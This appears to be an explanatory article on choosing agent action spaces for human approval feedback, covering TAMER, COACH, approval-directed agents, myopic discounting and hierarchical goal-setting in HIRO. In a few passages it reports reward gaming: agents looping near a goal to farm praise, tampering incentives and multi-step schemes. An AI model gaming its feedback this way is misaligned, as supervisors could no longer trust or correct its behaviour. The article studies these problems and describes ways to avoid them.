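# Designing agent action spaces for human approval feedback

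## Approval feedback and the choice of what counts as an action

Approval feedback is a person's judgement of how good an agent's action is, taking into account its likely consequences. Researchers use it to train software agents and robots on tasks where nobody can write down a satisfactory measure of success, or where a person can recognise good behaviour but not produce it. The technique belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error using a numerical signal. A program usually computes that signal, but with approval feedback a person, called the supervisor, provides it by judging actions one at a time.

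An agent's action space is the set of actions it can choose between at each decision. The quality of people's judgements depends partly on what the designer counts as an action. For a robot, an action might be a current sent to a motor, a position for the hand to move to, or an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf". Most people could judge the instruction at a glance, but hardly anyone could tell whether a motor current was a good choice.

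### States, actions and a robot arm

Consider a robot arm with seven joints that has 20 seconds to clear the cups from a table. The state is everything relevant about the situation at a given moment, here the angles and speeds of the joints and the positions of the cups. An action is what the agent chooses in that state, and a policy is the rule by which it chooses. A reward is a number that the agent receives after each action, say 1 whenever a cup reaches the tray and 0 otherwise. Standard reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, in which a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks the rewards that come later:

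r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is weighted at about 37%. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, and researchers call such an agent myopic. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, also define two quantities that matter for human feedback. The action value Q(s, a) is the discounted sum of rewards the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. The advantage is Q(s, a) minus the discounted sum the agent can expect if it follows its policy from s.

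A designer could give the arm either of two action spaces. In the first, each action is a motor command that sets a torque for each of the seven joints. The agent sends 50 commands a second, so one attempt at the task takes 1,000 actions. In the second, the agent chooses a target location for the hand, and a separate low-level controller keeps that target for five seconds. The attempt then takes four actions, each covering 250 motor commands. The arm might trace the same path in both cases, but the supervisor would have to judge 1,000 sets of torques with the first action space and only four hand locations with the second.

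### What approval means

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, give the definition in its most economical form. They write δ(s, a) for the supervisor's approval of action a in state s. If the supervisor, in state s, would rather the agent took a₁ than a₂, then

δ(s, a₁) > δ(s, a₂).

A policy is approval-optimal if it maximizes expected approval in every state. This definition depends only on the order of the actions within each state, so a rating of 0.8 in one state need not mean more than a rating of 0.6 in another.

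Unlike instantaneous reward, approval takes into account what an action leads to. When the hand moves towards a cup, the reward is 0 because the arm has not yet cleared anything, but a supervisor would approve of the move because of what follows. Approval also requires less of the supervisor than value advice, in which the supervisor estimates the total discounted reward that will follow an action. Anyone who can give correct value advice can also give approval, since the estimates rank the actions. But a supervisor may know that the cup nearest the edge should go first without being able to estimate the reward that would follow.

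Finally, a demonstration shows the agent which action to imitate, so it requires a person who can perform the task. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, note that many robots have more actuators than a simple interface can accommodate, so a person cannot demonstrate the task by remote control but can still judge the result. Uesato and colleagues add that standard imitation training penalises a mistake on a trivial action as heavily as one on a crucial action, whereas a supervisor can give widely different ratings when the choice matters and nearly equal ones when it does not.

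### Why the agent looks only one step ahead

The supervisor has already counted an action's later consequences, so an agent that also added up the approval of later actions would count those consequences twice. Uesato and colleagues therefore treat approval as if it were reward and set the discount factor γ to zero, so that at each step the agent takes the action with the highest expected approval. Google DeepMind researchers combined approval and myopia again in 2025 under the name MONA.

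There is also an empirical argument for myopia. A supervisor might praise the arm whenever it carries a cup closer to the tray and mostly stay silent when it drifts away. An agent that maximizes total praise would then do better by moving back and forth near the tray than by putting the last cup down, because putting it down ends the attempt and the praise. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call such loops positive circuits. In their experiment, people trained a simulated robot to cross a small grid to a goal, and 86.6% of the trainers created at least one such loop. Performance was best at low values of γ and collapsed as γ approached 1.

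The finding applies to tasks that end when the agent reaches the goal. Knox and Stone also ran a version in which reaching the goal sent the robot straight back to the start, so it did not lose future praise by finishing, and there an agent with γ = 0.99 learned well. That agent could also learn from the feedback where the goal was, so it could cope better with changes in the environment than a myopic agent, which learns only which step to take in each state. Clearing a table does end, so the case for myopia holds for the arm, but Knox and Stone describe the trainer of a myopic agent as having to micromanage it. According to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a myopic agent is safer in that it is less prone to multi-step schemes, but the user has to decide which action deserves credit for a later success and becomes responsible for foreseeing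 long-term harm.

How much a supervisor must know to give good approval feedback depends on the action space. The guarantees that Uesato and colleagues prove assume a supervisor who knows the environment well enough that following their approval at each step also yields the highest long-run return. This is plausible when the agent chooses among four locations on a table. It is less plausible when the agent issues a thousand torque commands, because the supervisor would have to know, for example, which elbow movement at second three would make the robot drop a cup at second nine.

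### From TAMER and COACH to approval-directed agents

TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) is the earliest of the systems that Uesato and colleagues take the method from. A person watches the agent and signals good or bad, and the program learns to predict this signal and takes the action it predicts will be rated highest. Knox and Stone tested it on Tetris with nine trainers, four of whom had no background in computer science. By the third game, the agents cleared about 66 lines on average, while the best self-taught program in their comparison cleared 5. After thousands of games, other self-taught programs cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, far more than any of the human-trained agents.

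A person playing Tetris moves and rotates each piece as it falls. The TAMER agent instead chose the piece's final resting place from a list of legal placements, and a subroutine moved and rotated the piece into place. The trainers therefore judged something close to a goal location and had time to react before the next piece. Knox and Stone acknowledged that their algorithm, as implemented, needed that time. Their results cannot show how much the choice of action helped, because every other Tetris learner they knew of also chose placements.

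Two different algorithms are called COACH. The one that Uesato and colleagues cite, Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans, collects corrections rather than ratings. For each dimension of the action, the teacher indicates whether it should have been larger or smaller. Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks*, extended it to neural networks and taught an agent to drive a simulated racing car by setting steering, acceleration and brake. With human teachers, they found it better to combine these dimensions. "Forward" meant more acceleration and less brake, and "left" meant turning the wheel left with less acceleration. The teacher could then give corrections in ordinary driving terms while the agent still output three numbers.

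The other COACH, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, does use ratings, and the experiment behind it complicates the definition of approval. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people to train a virtual dog and rate its every move from −50 to 50. All participants eventually saw the dog set off on the same acceptable but roundabout route. Its first step received an average of +9.8 from people whose dog had previously walked straight through forbidden cells, −10.8 from those whose dog had earlier taken the best route, and −18.3 from those whose dog had taken the roundabout route all along. People rated the move against what they had come to expect of the dog, which is roughly what the advantage measures.

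A fixed function δ(s, a) is therefore an idealization. Under any one policy, the order of the actions in a state is still preserved, because the advantage subtracts the same amount from each. This may not hold for old ratings, which were given relative to a policy the agent no longer follows. Uesato and colleagues note that approval should ideally track the agent's current policy and worry that people might find this unnatural, though the dog trainers did something similar without being asked. The algorithm's interpretation of the feedback also matters. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that this second COACH can settle on inferior behaviour under each of three plausible interpretations of what trainers mean, including advantage, and proved that a modified version converges under all three.

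Paul Christiano gave the idea a more general form in his 2014 proposal for approval-directed agents, on which Uesato and colleagues build. His agent estimates how highly a supervisor would rate each available action after considering it at length, and takes the one with the highest expected rating. An action has to look good to both the agent and the supervisor, so the less capable of them limits the quality of the agent's decisions. Christiano also saw that ranking actions is not enough when the agent is uncertain. Suppose the agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes the supervisor knows whether it will. If the supervisor always rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, the agent will drive across, because crossing is very probably the best action and the ratings don't reflect how bad a collapse would be.

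He noted that the scheme cannot extend to the lowest-level operations. A program moves data from one register to another because that is the next instruction. If it first had to work out whether the supervisor would approve, it would have to move more data between registers, and each of those moves would need its own check, without end. A designer therefore has to decide which choices go to a supervisor and which the machinery makes automatically.

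### A suggestion without a test

In their discussion, Uesato and colleagues write that choices in agent design may greatly affect how well one can elicit useful approval from people. For a robot, they write, supervising low-level actuator commands "would be less natural than supervising actions specifying goal locations". They suggest that research on structured action spaces might help, since these are built from larger and more meaningful units such as goals or language instructions. They also point to preference elicitation, which studies how to choose and word questions to learn what a person wants. They predict that real-world uses of approval would probably involve high-level actions, which they expect to be easier to judge and to leave the agent more flexibility.

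They did not test any of this, and they introduce the passage with "While not addressed in this work". The paper's main subject is decoupled approval, in which the supervisor rates an action sampled separately from the one the agent carries out. In the experiments, the approval came from a neural network rather than a person. The network had already learned the tasks with access to the true rewards, and each action's score was its estimated Q value minus the average over all actions. Such a network can easily rate a slight turn of the body in a simulated room, so the experiments could not show whether a human supervisor would find this difficult.

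### When feedback is usable

Approval feedback can be accurate, consistent and quick enough to train on only if the supervisor can understand the actions, tell better ones from worse ones, and judge enough of them in the time available. Most people can't interpret seven torques for the next fiftieth of a second, but they can understand a goal location such as "over the tray". An engineer who does understand torques may still be unable to rank two commands that leave the arm in almost the same position. If each judgement takes five seconds, judging every action in one attempt takes 83 minutes with motor commands and 20 seconds with goal locations. A hundred attempts take about 139 hours or about 33 minutes. Systems such as TAMER reduce this time by letting the trainer comment on some actions and predicting the feedback for the rest, but the predictions still depend on judgements that a person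 was able to make.

An action can also be easy to understand but hard to evaluate. Everybody understands "two centimetres further left on the tray", but few could say whether it is an improvement.

A common formula for noisy judgement makes the ability to tell actions apart more precise. The probability that the supervisor prefers action A to action B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(v_A − v_B))).

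Here v_A and v_B are the actual worth of the two actions, including their later consequences, exp is the exponential function, and β ≥ 0 measures how sensitive the supervisor is to a difference in worth. At β = 0, the supervisor is equally likely to pick either action. As β grows, the probability of picking the better action approaches 1, unless the two are equally good. Zhang and colleagues report a version of this model for comparisons between short clips of behaviour, in which the worth of a clip is the sum of its rewards and β is 1.

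Suppose β is 1 and sending the hand to the right location instead of the wrong one is worth 2 units. The supervisor then chooses the right location 88% of the time. If we spread the same 2 units evenly over the 250 motor commands that the location replaces, each command is worth 0.008 units, and the supervisor picks the better command 50.2% of the time.

The even spread is a simplification, since a command that opens the gripper too early matters far more than the commands around it. Using one β for both action spaces is another simplification, because a supervisor who cannot read torques at all has a β near zero for them, whatever is at stake. The formula also covers only random error, which averages out over many judgements. If a supervisor regularly prefers the worse of two actions because it looks tidier on camera, no allowed value of β describes that preference, and more judgements of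 the same kind will not correct the error.

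## Why people judge low-level commands badly

The arm example assumed that every motor command contributes equally to the value of a hand location. Even without that assumption, two short commands differ little in value, because an action's effect on value depends on how long the agent holds it. Researchers first found this problem in learning algorithms that had no human judge.

### Short commands make little difference

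Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, examined what happens when an agent acts, say, 50 times a second instead of 10. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, holds it for a short time δt and then follows its policy again. While it holds the action, it earns reward at a rate of r(s, a) per second and the state changes at a rate of F(s, a) per second. Let V(s) be the discounted reward the agent can expect if it follows its policy from s, and let γ be the discount per second. The value of the action is then

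Q(s, a) = r(s, a)·δt + γ^δt · V(s′), where s′ ≈ s + F(s, a)·δt.

When δt is small, s′ lies close to s, so V(s′) differs from V(s) only by the slope of V, written ∇V(s), times the distance travelled. If we subtract the value of one action from that of another, V(s) cancels and leaves

Q(s, a₁) − Q(s, a₂) ≈ δt × [r(s, a₁) − r(s, a₂) + ∇V(s)·(F(s, a₁) − F(s, a₂))].

The bracket contains the difference in reward per second, plus the difference in how fast the two actions take the agent towards better states. Neither depends on δt, so halving how long the agent holds each action halves the gap between their Q-values. In the limit as δt goes to zero, Q(s, a) equals V(s) for every action and no longer indicates which action is best.

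For a program that estimates Q, this means that a fixed amount of estimation error eventually swamps the differences between actions. Tallec and colleagues found that two standard algorithms of this kind collapsed when the time steps became small. The remedy goes back to a 1994 method by Baird called advantage updating, in which the program learns the advantage divided by the length of the step:

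A(s, a) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / δt.

This quantity stays at a sensible size however short the steps are, and Tallec and colleagues used it to get similar performance over a wide range of step lengths.

The remedy does not work with a human supervisor. Someone who sees almost no difference between two commands gives ratings that are mostly error, and multiplying those ratings by 50 also multiplies the error by 50. A supervisor who instead imagines each command continuing for a whole second is in effect judging a longer action.

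Suppose one of two commands is better by one unit for every second the arm holds it, and β in the logistic model of judgement is 1.

| Time the arm holds each action | Gap in worth | Chance that one judgement is right | Judgements needed for a 95% chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 seconds | 0.02 | 50.5% | about 27,000 |
| 0.2 seconds | 0.2 | 55.0% | about 270 |
| 1 second | 1 | 73.1% | 11 |
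| 5 seconds | 5 | 99.3% | 1 |

For short actions, the number of judgements needed to rank two commands grows with the inverse square of the holding time, so commands held for a tenth as long need a hundred times as many judgements. At five seconds each, 27,000 judgements take more than 37 hours, and they rank only one pair of commands in one state.

It helps only a little if the learner knows how unreliable the supervisor is. Advise, a method that Zhang and colleagues describe, assumes that each label of "right" or "wrong" is correct with probability C. If an action has received Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, Advise sets the probability that the action is good at

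C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

With C = 0.505, an action needs a surplus of about 147 "right" labels before this probability reaches 95%, compared with a surplus of one when C = 0.993.

These figures are illustrative. They assume independent judgements, but one person's mistakes tend to recur. They also assume that the gap grows in proportion to time, which holds only for short actions. After a few seconds the hand may have reached the wrong cup, and waiting longer makes the choice no worse. If the gap stops growing at 2 units, the supervisor picks the better five-second action 88% of the time instead of 99.3%. The gap can also close if both actions end with the same cup on the tray. Finally, the derivation assumes that value changes smoothly with the state, which is false at the moment a gripper releases a cup.

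Short commands also weaken a myopic agent by reducing how far ahead it looks. Tallec and colleagues use the rule of thumb that an agent looks about δt/(1 − γ) seconds ahead, where δt is the length of a step in seconds and γ is here the discount per step. A myopic agent has γ = 0, so it looks ahead by one step, which is five seconds if it chooses hand locations and a fiftieth of a second if it chooses motor commands. An agent that chooses motor commands therefore relies on the supervisor to foresee everything after that fiftieth of a second.

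### Ratings arrive late

So far the supervisor has had unlimited time to compare two commands, but in TAMER the agent has moved on by the time the supervisor presses a key. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, assume that nobody can respond in less than 0.2 seconds. As a guide, they use a 1984 study by Hockley in which average response times ranged from about 0.54 to 1.09 seconds. An arm that receives 50 commands a second executes 10 of them in 0.2 seconds and between 27 and 55 in the average response times. Knox and Stone did not look for an exact threshold, but in their experience people can rate individual actions when they are several seconds apart and cannot when several occur each second.

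Their solution is to divide each rating among recent actions. The designer chooses a probability distribution f for the delay between an action and the trainer's response. If an action began t₁ seconds before the key press and ended t₂ seconds before it, its share of the rating is the probability that the delay fell between those times:

credit = ∫ f(x) dx, from t₂ to t₁.

The shares add up to 1. Knox and Stone used this method on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a simulated car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough momentum to reach the top. The agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, and the distribution was uniform between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, so an action entirely inside this window received 37.5% of the rating. With the same window, each rating would be split among 20 of the robot arm's commands, with 5% going to each.

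Nineteen people trained Mountain Car agents. Over the first five attempts at the hill, their agents did better on average than two versions of a well-tuned program that learned by itself, though one of those versions then caught up. Knox and Stone describe the gains as less dramatic than in Tetris, where the agent acted less than once a second. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of timing, because the two games differ in almost every other way, including how well the self-taught programs play them.

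Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, extended the method to neural networks that learn from screen images, and changed how the agent uses the credit. The original TAMER adjusts its model until a weighted blend of its predictions for the recent actions matches the rating. Deep TAMER compares each recent action with the full rating h separately, and minimises

w × [Ĥ(s, a) − h]²,

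where Ĥ(s, a) is the rating it predicts for the action and w is the action's credit. The window usually ran from 0.2 to 4 seconds before the key press. For the robot arm, that would cover 190 motor commands, and one press of "good" would push the predictions for all of them towards the same value.

If some of those commands were mistakes, the agent can learn this only if they also appear in stretches of behaviour that the trainer disliked. A credit window therefore works well when neighbouring actions deserve similar ratings, as when a car accelerates in one direction for half a second, but badly when a single wrong command sits among many right ones. In both cases the person is judging a stretch of behaviour, and the algorithm infers a rating for each command from that judgement.

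An alternative is to slow the agent down. *A Need for Speed* (Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2016) tested this with 60 people recruited online, who rewarded and punished a virtual dog until it carried out commands such as "move the blue chair to the purple room". The dog moved one square at a time through a simple house. In one condition it took a step every half second, in another every two seconds, and in two more it varied its pace between those limits, slowing down when it was unsure which step was best. Each person trained two dogs with different speed patterns in the same three houses.

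The variable-speed dog learned in significantly fewer steps than the fast dog and in significantly less time than the slow one. Its trainers also gave explicit feedback on a larger share of its slow steps than of its quick ones. One trainer wrote that the slower pace was less stressful and left time to decide. But the share of tasks that people trained successfully did not differ significantly between the speeds, so the paper's claim that the variable-speed dog "dominates" the others is too strong. Among people with a preference, 73% favoured a dog with a constant speed because they found it easier to predict or control.

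Success rates hardly changed, perhaps because half a second was already enough for this task. A step to the next square is easy to see, and anyone who knows where the chair should go can usually tell whether the dog is heading the right way. The learning algorithm could also learn from a trainer's silence, so a missed key press mattered less.

Slowing the simulated arm a hundredfold would give the supervisor two seconds for each motor command and stretch a 20-second attempt to 33 minutes. This would solve the problem of delay, because the supervisor could respond to every command. But any two candidate commands would still leave the arm in almost the same place, so they would differ no more in value than before. Slow motion also mostly works only in simulation and recordings. As Knox and Stone point out, a real helicopter's flight can't be slowed this way.

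### Commands with no meaning of their own

People cannot judge some actions even when they have plenty of time and a lot is at stake. In a post on approval-directed algorithm learning, Paul Christiano gives the example of a supervisor judging the action "write the current input to memory location 1724". The action is useful if the agent later reads that location at the right moment, useless if it never does, and harmful if the location held something the agent still needed.

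Physics determines what a motor command will do to an arm, so a simulator could show the supervisor the result. But the supervisor could understand the computer perfectly and still not know whether the memory operation was good, because that depends on what the agent will do later. For example, the agent should write the input to location 1724 if it has learned to look for it there, but not if it has learned to look in location 1725.

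Early in training, the agent has no settled habit of reading from any location, so the supervisor has no reason to approve of one rather than another. If the supervisor picks one arbitrarily and rewards it, the reward helps only if later feedback also teaches the agent to read from the same place. If the agent's habits then change, the old approval becomes misleading. In the logistic model, β is zero for this supervisor, so neither a larger gap nor more judgements would help. A supervisor might reasonably judge "remember the customer's address", a different action that includes the later retrieval.

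Physical movements can have a milder form of the same defect. A robot that swings its elbow outwards may be preparing to reach round a bottle or making a mistake, and an observer can't tell which until the next second of movement. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) write in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* that people find it harder to tell whether an action in a given state is good when the body has many degrees of freedom and does not resemble a human one. They consider it more natural to ask people which of several stretches of behaviour they prefer.

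Burn, Crabbe and Hwa (2021), in *Let's Do the Time Warp Again*, describe a related mismatch in systems where a teacher helps an agent choose its actions. People and computers operate at different speeds, so it is hard to translate what a person sees as one choice into the agent's choices. A supervisor may see reaching round a bottle as a single decision, but if it takes two seconds, the arm receives 100 commands.

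### What happens when people correct each command

The best direct evidence on human errors at this level comes from an experiment in which people gave corrections rather than ratings. Robot trainers often use a method called DAgger. The robot attempts the task with its current policy, then a person reviews the recording and states which command it should have received at each point. The robot learns from these corrections and tries again. This method is attractive because the corrections cover the situations the robot gets into, including those that follow its own mistakes.

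*Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) compared correcting a robot's own attempts with ordinary demonstration. Ten students familiar with robotics taught a robot to push one object clear of a cluster. The robot could only rotate its base and extend its arm, by at most 1.5 degrees and one centimetre per command. Every student first gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller. They then gave 40 more to train one version of the robot, and corrected 40 of the robot's own attempts to train another. To correct an attempt, they watched a video of it at half speed and indicated the right command with a mouse, while an overlay showed the command's size.

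The robots that learned from demonstrations alone succeeded in about 60% of tests, and those that learned partly from corrections in about 40%. Laskey and colleagues thought this might be because the robot's mistakes took it into awkward positions, where it had to learn complicated recoveries, and because people were bad at choosing commands after the fact.

As a test of the second explanation, five of the students steered the robot again and then entered, for their own recorded movements, the commands they had just used. Their answers still matched the actual commands poorly. The correlation was 0.60 for rotation and 0.22 for extension, where 1 would be a perfect match.

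This check involved only five people and was done after the main experiment, so it does not establish how much of the difference in success came from human error. A simulation in the same paper gives some indirect support. With a flexible learning model and a perfect artificial supervisor, corrections worked as well as demonstrations. They still did when the supervisor's answer was random 30% of the time, although learning took more data. Random mistakes alone therefore do not seem to explain why corrections did worse with people. But the simulated robot moved around a simple grid, where recovering from an error is much easier than backing an arm out of a cluster of blocks.

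Correcting a command also requires more than approving one. The students had to produce an exact size and direction, while a supervisor giving approval only has to recognise that one option is better than another. Someone who cannot say whether the arm should extend by four or seven millimetres may still see that it should not retract. However, Laskey and colleagues cite earlier work in which corrections of this kind helped a small drone learn to fly through a forest.

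A supervisor who approves or rejects a proposed motor command has to predict its effect. The students had to do the same when they corrected a recording, even with the slower video, because nobody would carry out their corrections. This put them at a disadvantage compared with steering the robot with the controller, when they saw at once what each command did and could adjust the next.

Laskey and colleagues also describe a racing car that reaches a fork between a paved road and a muddy one. An early version of its policy takes the muddy road. The supervisor objects to that turn but agrees with almost every steering command that follows, because those commands are sensible for a car already on the muddy road. The policy therefore looks nearly perfect when judged by the share of commands the supervisor agrees with. A learner that can treat the fork separately from the rest of the road may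 still correct the turn, but in a simpler learner that has to compromise between states, the many sensible commands can outweigh the one serious mistake.

### Why it worked in a bowling game

Deep TAMER learned from ratings of very short actions despite these problems. Warnell and colleagues tested it on the Atari game Bowling, in which the agent chose about 20 times a second between moving up, moving down, bowling and doing nothing. Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes. After seven minutes, the agents' average score was higher than their trainers', and by the end it was higher than a professional game tester's. Six of the nine agents ended up playing better than the people who trained them. The original TAMER learned nothing useful from the same screen images, so Deep TAMER's success was partly due to its neural network, which had learned to compress those images before people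 began training the agents.

The game also suited human judges. Very few decisions matter in a turn: where to stand, when to release the ball, and whether and when to make it spin. Judges can see the result within seconds. The trainers tended to wait for the pins to fall before they responded, usually two to four seconds after the throw or the spin, so they were in effect rating the whole turn.

The credit window had to allow for how late people responded. In a small comparison, Warnell and colleagues replaced their window with a distribution from the earlier TAMER work, which gives almost no credit to events more than two seconds before the response. Agents trained with it did worse, probably because most of the credit went to frames in which the ball was already rolling and the agent had nothing left to decide.

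Bowling also avoids the problem of the shrinking gap. The agent may press "bowl" for only a twentieth of a second, but it cannot take the ball back. The value of the game jumps at that moment, which breaks the smoothness assumption behind Tallec and colleagues' result. The release would matter just as much if the frames were shorter. The result does apply to the earlier movements up and down, where one frame more or less changes little, but the trainers did not need to judge those frames separately because the pins showed whether the final position was right.

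*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended the rating-based version of COACH to neural networks, under the name Deep COACH. It tested the algorithm on screen images from Minecraft, a three-dimensional game that is more complex than the bowling game used for Deep TAMER. Deep COACH treats each rating as a comment on what the agent was doing a fixed number of steps earlier. Zhang and colleagues count it as a success in their 2021 survey, which suggests that Deep TAMER's success was not peculiar to bowling.

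The robot arm would be a harder case for either method. If an elbow movement at second three causes the arm to drop a cup at second nine, a trainer who waits for the visible result responds at least six seconds late. With its four-second window, Deep TAMER would assign none of that feedback to the elbow movement, and would lower the predicted ratings of the harmless commands just before the cup fell.

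## Goal locations as actions

The TAMER agent that played Tetris chose a resting place for each piece, and a subroutine moved the piece there. A robot that chooses goal locations needs a low-level controller to move it to them, and the controller usually has to learn how. In *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018) trained together a policy that sets goals and a controller that tries to reach them. Uesato and colleagues cite this work when they suggest goal locations as actions, although it used no human feedback.

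### How the two levels learn

Nachum and colleagues call their system HIRO. Its high-level policy chooses a goal every c steps, and its controller chooses a command at every step. The goal is a desired change in the state, so a goal g_t asks the controller to bring the state close to s_t + g_t within c steps. After each step, the agent subtracts the progress it has made:

g_{t+1} = s_t + g_t − s_{t+1}.

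If a hand starts at 0 cm with a goal of +30 cm and the first command moves it to 1 cm, the goal becomes +29 cm. The controller's reward is the remaining distance with a minus sign:

r_t = −‖s_t + g_t − s_{t+1}‖.

In the example, the first reward is −29. Because the controller receives a reward at every step, it can start learning long before the agent first completes the task. The high-level policy learns from the task reward, summed over the c steps. Both levels use a discount factor of 0.99, so both give substantial weight to later rewards.

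HIRO trains both levels together and learns repeatedly from stored experience, which becomes outdated as the controller improves. An early record might show that a goal of +30 cm moved the hand only 18 cm because the controller was still poor. Once the controller can move the hand the full 30 cm, the old record misleads the high-level policy about what the goal does.

HIRO therefore relabels the record with a goal for which the current controller would have sent the same commands. It looks for the goal g̃ that maximizes

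−½ Σ ‖a_i − μ(s_i, g̃_i)‖²,

where a_i is the command the old controller sent at step i and μ(s_i, g̃_i) is the command the current controller would send. HIRO tries only ten candidates: the original goal, the change that actually occurred, and eight random goals centred on that change. In the example, the new label would probably be close to +18 cm, which is roughly what the current controller would need to hear to repeat the old movement.

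Nachum and colleagues tested HIRO on a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", which moves by applying torques to its joints ten times a second. The ant had to reach the end of a U-shaped corridor in one task, push a block out of its way in another, and push a block into a chasm and walk across in a third. The best policies from ten training runs succeeded in 99%, 92% and 66% of attempts on average. A single policy without goals made almost no progress. HIRO often did quite well without relabelling, but relabelling helped significantly in the two tasks with blocks. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) later compared relabelling methods on a U-shaped ant maze, and HIRO's method did better than a hindsight method.

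### Adding the supervisor

A designer can use approval feedback by replacing the high-level task reward with the supervisor's score and setting the high-level discount factor to zero. The controller still learns only from the distance to the goal location.

```
repeat for each attempt:
    observe the state s
    repeat until the attempt ends:
        high-level policy proposes a goal location g
        supervisor scores the proposal: d = δ(s, g)
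        train the high-level policy on (s, g, d), with γ = 0
        repeat c times:
            controller sends a motor command, given s and g
            observe the new state s′
            controller's reward = −(distance from the hand to g)
            train the controller on this reward, with γ > 0
            s = s′
```

For the robot arm, c is 250. Suppose there are two cups on the table, one of them close to the edge, and the gripper closes automatically at a cup and opens over the tray. The high-level policy first proposes the cup in the middle of the table, and the supervisor scores this 0.5 because the other cup might fall. On a later attempt, the policy proposes the cup at the edge and receives 0.9, so it becomes more likely to choose that cup first. The hand is 40 cm away, and the controller's reward rises from about −40 to 0 as the hand approaches. The remaining goals are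 the tray, the middle cup and the tray again. By the end of this attempt, the supervisor has given four scores, and the controller has received 1,000 rewards that didn't depend on whether the goals were sensible.

The agent is myopic only in its choice of goals. The controller still has to plan ahead within each five-second stretch. As a rule of thumb, an agent looks δt/(1 − γ) seconds ahead, so a controller issuing 50 commands a second needs a discount factor γ of about 0.996 to look five seconds ahead. Uesato and colleagues suggest a similar division when they describe instructions to a controller that its designers optimized non-myopically in a narrow domain.

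HIRO's relabelling may still be appropriate if the supervisor gives the score after the arm moves, because the score then partly reflects what the arm did. A score given before the arm moves is a judgement of the proposed location, so it would be a mistake to transfer it to another location because the controller failed to reach the proposed one.

Early scores can also go out of date. A supervisor might reject a location next to a glass bottle while the controller is clumsy, then approve of it once the controller has improved. The designer could avoid this by training the controller first, then freezing it. Nachum and colleagues tried this with HIRO and found that it helped in a simple task, in which the ant gathered apples and avoided bombs, but hurt in the harder navigation tasks, where the controller needed to keep learning as the ant reached new places.

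### Which goals a person can read

A hand position is easy to show as a marker on a camera image. An object placement, such as "this cup at this spot on the tray", may be even easier to judge, because the supervisor cares about the cups rather than the hand. However, specifying only the placement leaves more to the controller, which must also determine how to grip the cup. Object placements are similar to spoken instructions, which can also describe goals that are hard to draw.

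A target image shows how the scene should look when the controller has finished. It is easy to understand, but it contains far more detail than the supervisor needs to approve. If the image shows the cup on the tray, the hand raised and a spoon slightly moved, the supervisor can't tell whether the controller will treat the spoon's new position as part of the goal. An image generator may also produce a scene that the robot can't bring about.

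Some systems represent goals as latent vectors, which are lists of numbers whose meaning a neural network learns during training. A supervisor can't judge such a list directly. A designer could train a second network to turn each vector into a picture, but the supervisor would then approve the picture while the controller pursued the vector, and the two might not match.

HIRO's own goals are only partly readable. Nachum and colleagues accepted that the ant's position was a more natural goal, but they wanted a method that did not need a hand-designed goal space. Each goal therefore specifies the position and orientation of the body and the angle of every limb. A program could draw the goal as a second, transparent ant. But a supervisor who wants the ant to turn left has no reason to prefer one angle of its back leg to another, so approval of that part of the goal would be arbitrary.

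HIRO also doesn't require a goal to be a place the ant will reach. If a distant, unreachable goal makes the ant run in a useful direction, the high-level policy can earn task reward by proposing it. This does no harm when task reward is the only feedback, but a supervisor who takes the goal literally would probably reject it.

HIRO performed better with readable goals, which were ordinary positions and angles, than with goals that a network invented. When Nachum and colleagues gave it learned goals in the style of an earlier system, FeUdal Networks, success fell to zero in all three navigation tasks, and the score for gathering apples fell from 3.02 to 0.03. They attribute HIRO's advantage to the controller, which receives useful rewards from the start when its goals are positions and angles.

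This comparison favoured readable goals in one respect, because the simulator supplied the ant's exact position and joint angles. A robot with only a camera must first learn to extract them from images. Nachum and colleagues also had to build their own version of FeUdal Networks because its official code was not available.

### How much teaching goals save

Few studies have directly tested approval of goals, but research on other kinds of teaching shows how much effort a supervisor might save. *Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Le, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) introduces a method in which a teacher supplies correct subgoals first and correct commands only where the agent needs them. If an attempt fails, the teacher states which subgoal the agent should have chosen at each decision, then goes through the attempt in order until something goes wrong. The teacher labels the commands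 on that stretch only if the agent chose the right subgoal but failed to reach it.

In the example of the racing car that turns onto a muddy road, the teacher would correct the turn and ignore the sensible steering commands that came after it, so those commands could not outweigh the one serious mistake.

Le and colleagues also work out an upper limit on the cost of teaching. If an attempt has H_hi subgoals with H_lo commands each, a failed attempt requires at most H_hi subgoal labels, H_hi checks and H_lo command labels. Without subgoals, the teacher has to label all H_hi × H_lo commands. For the robot arm, this gives

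4 + 4 + 250 = 258 instead of 4 × 250 = 1,000.

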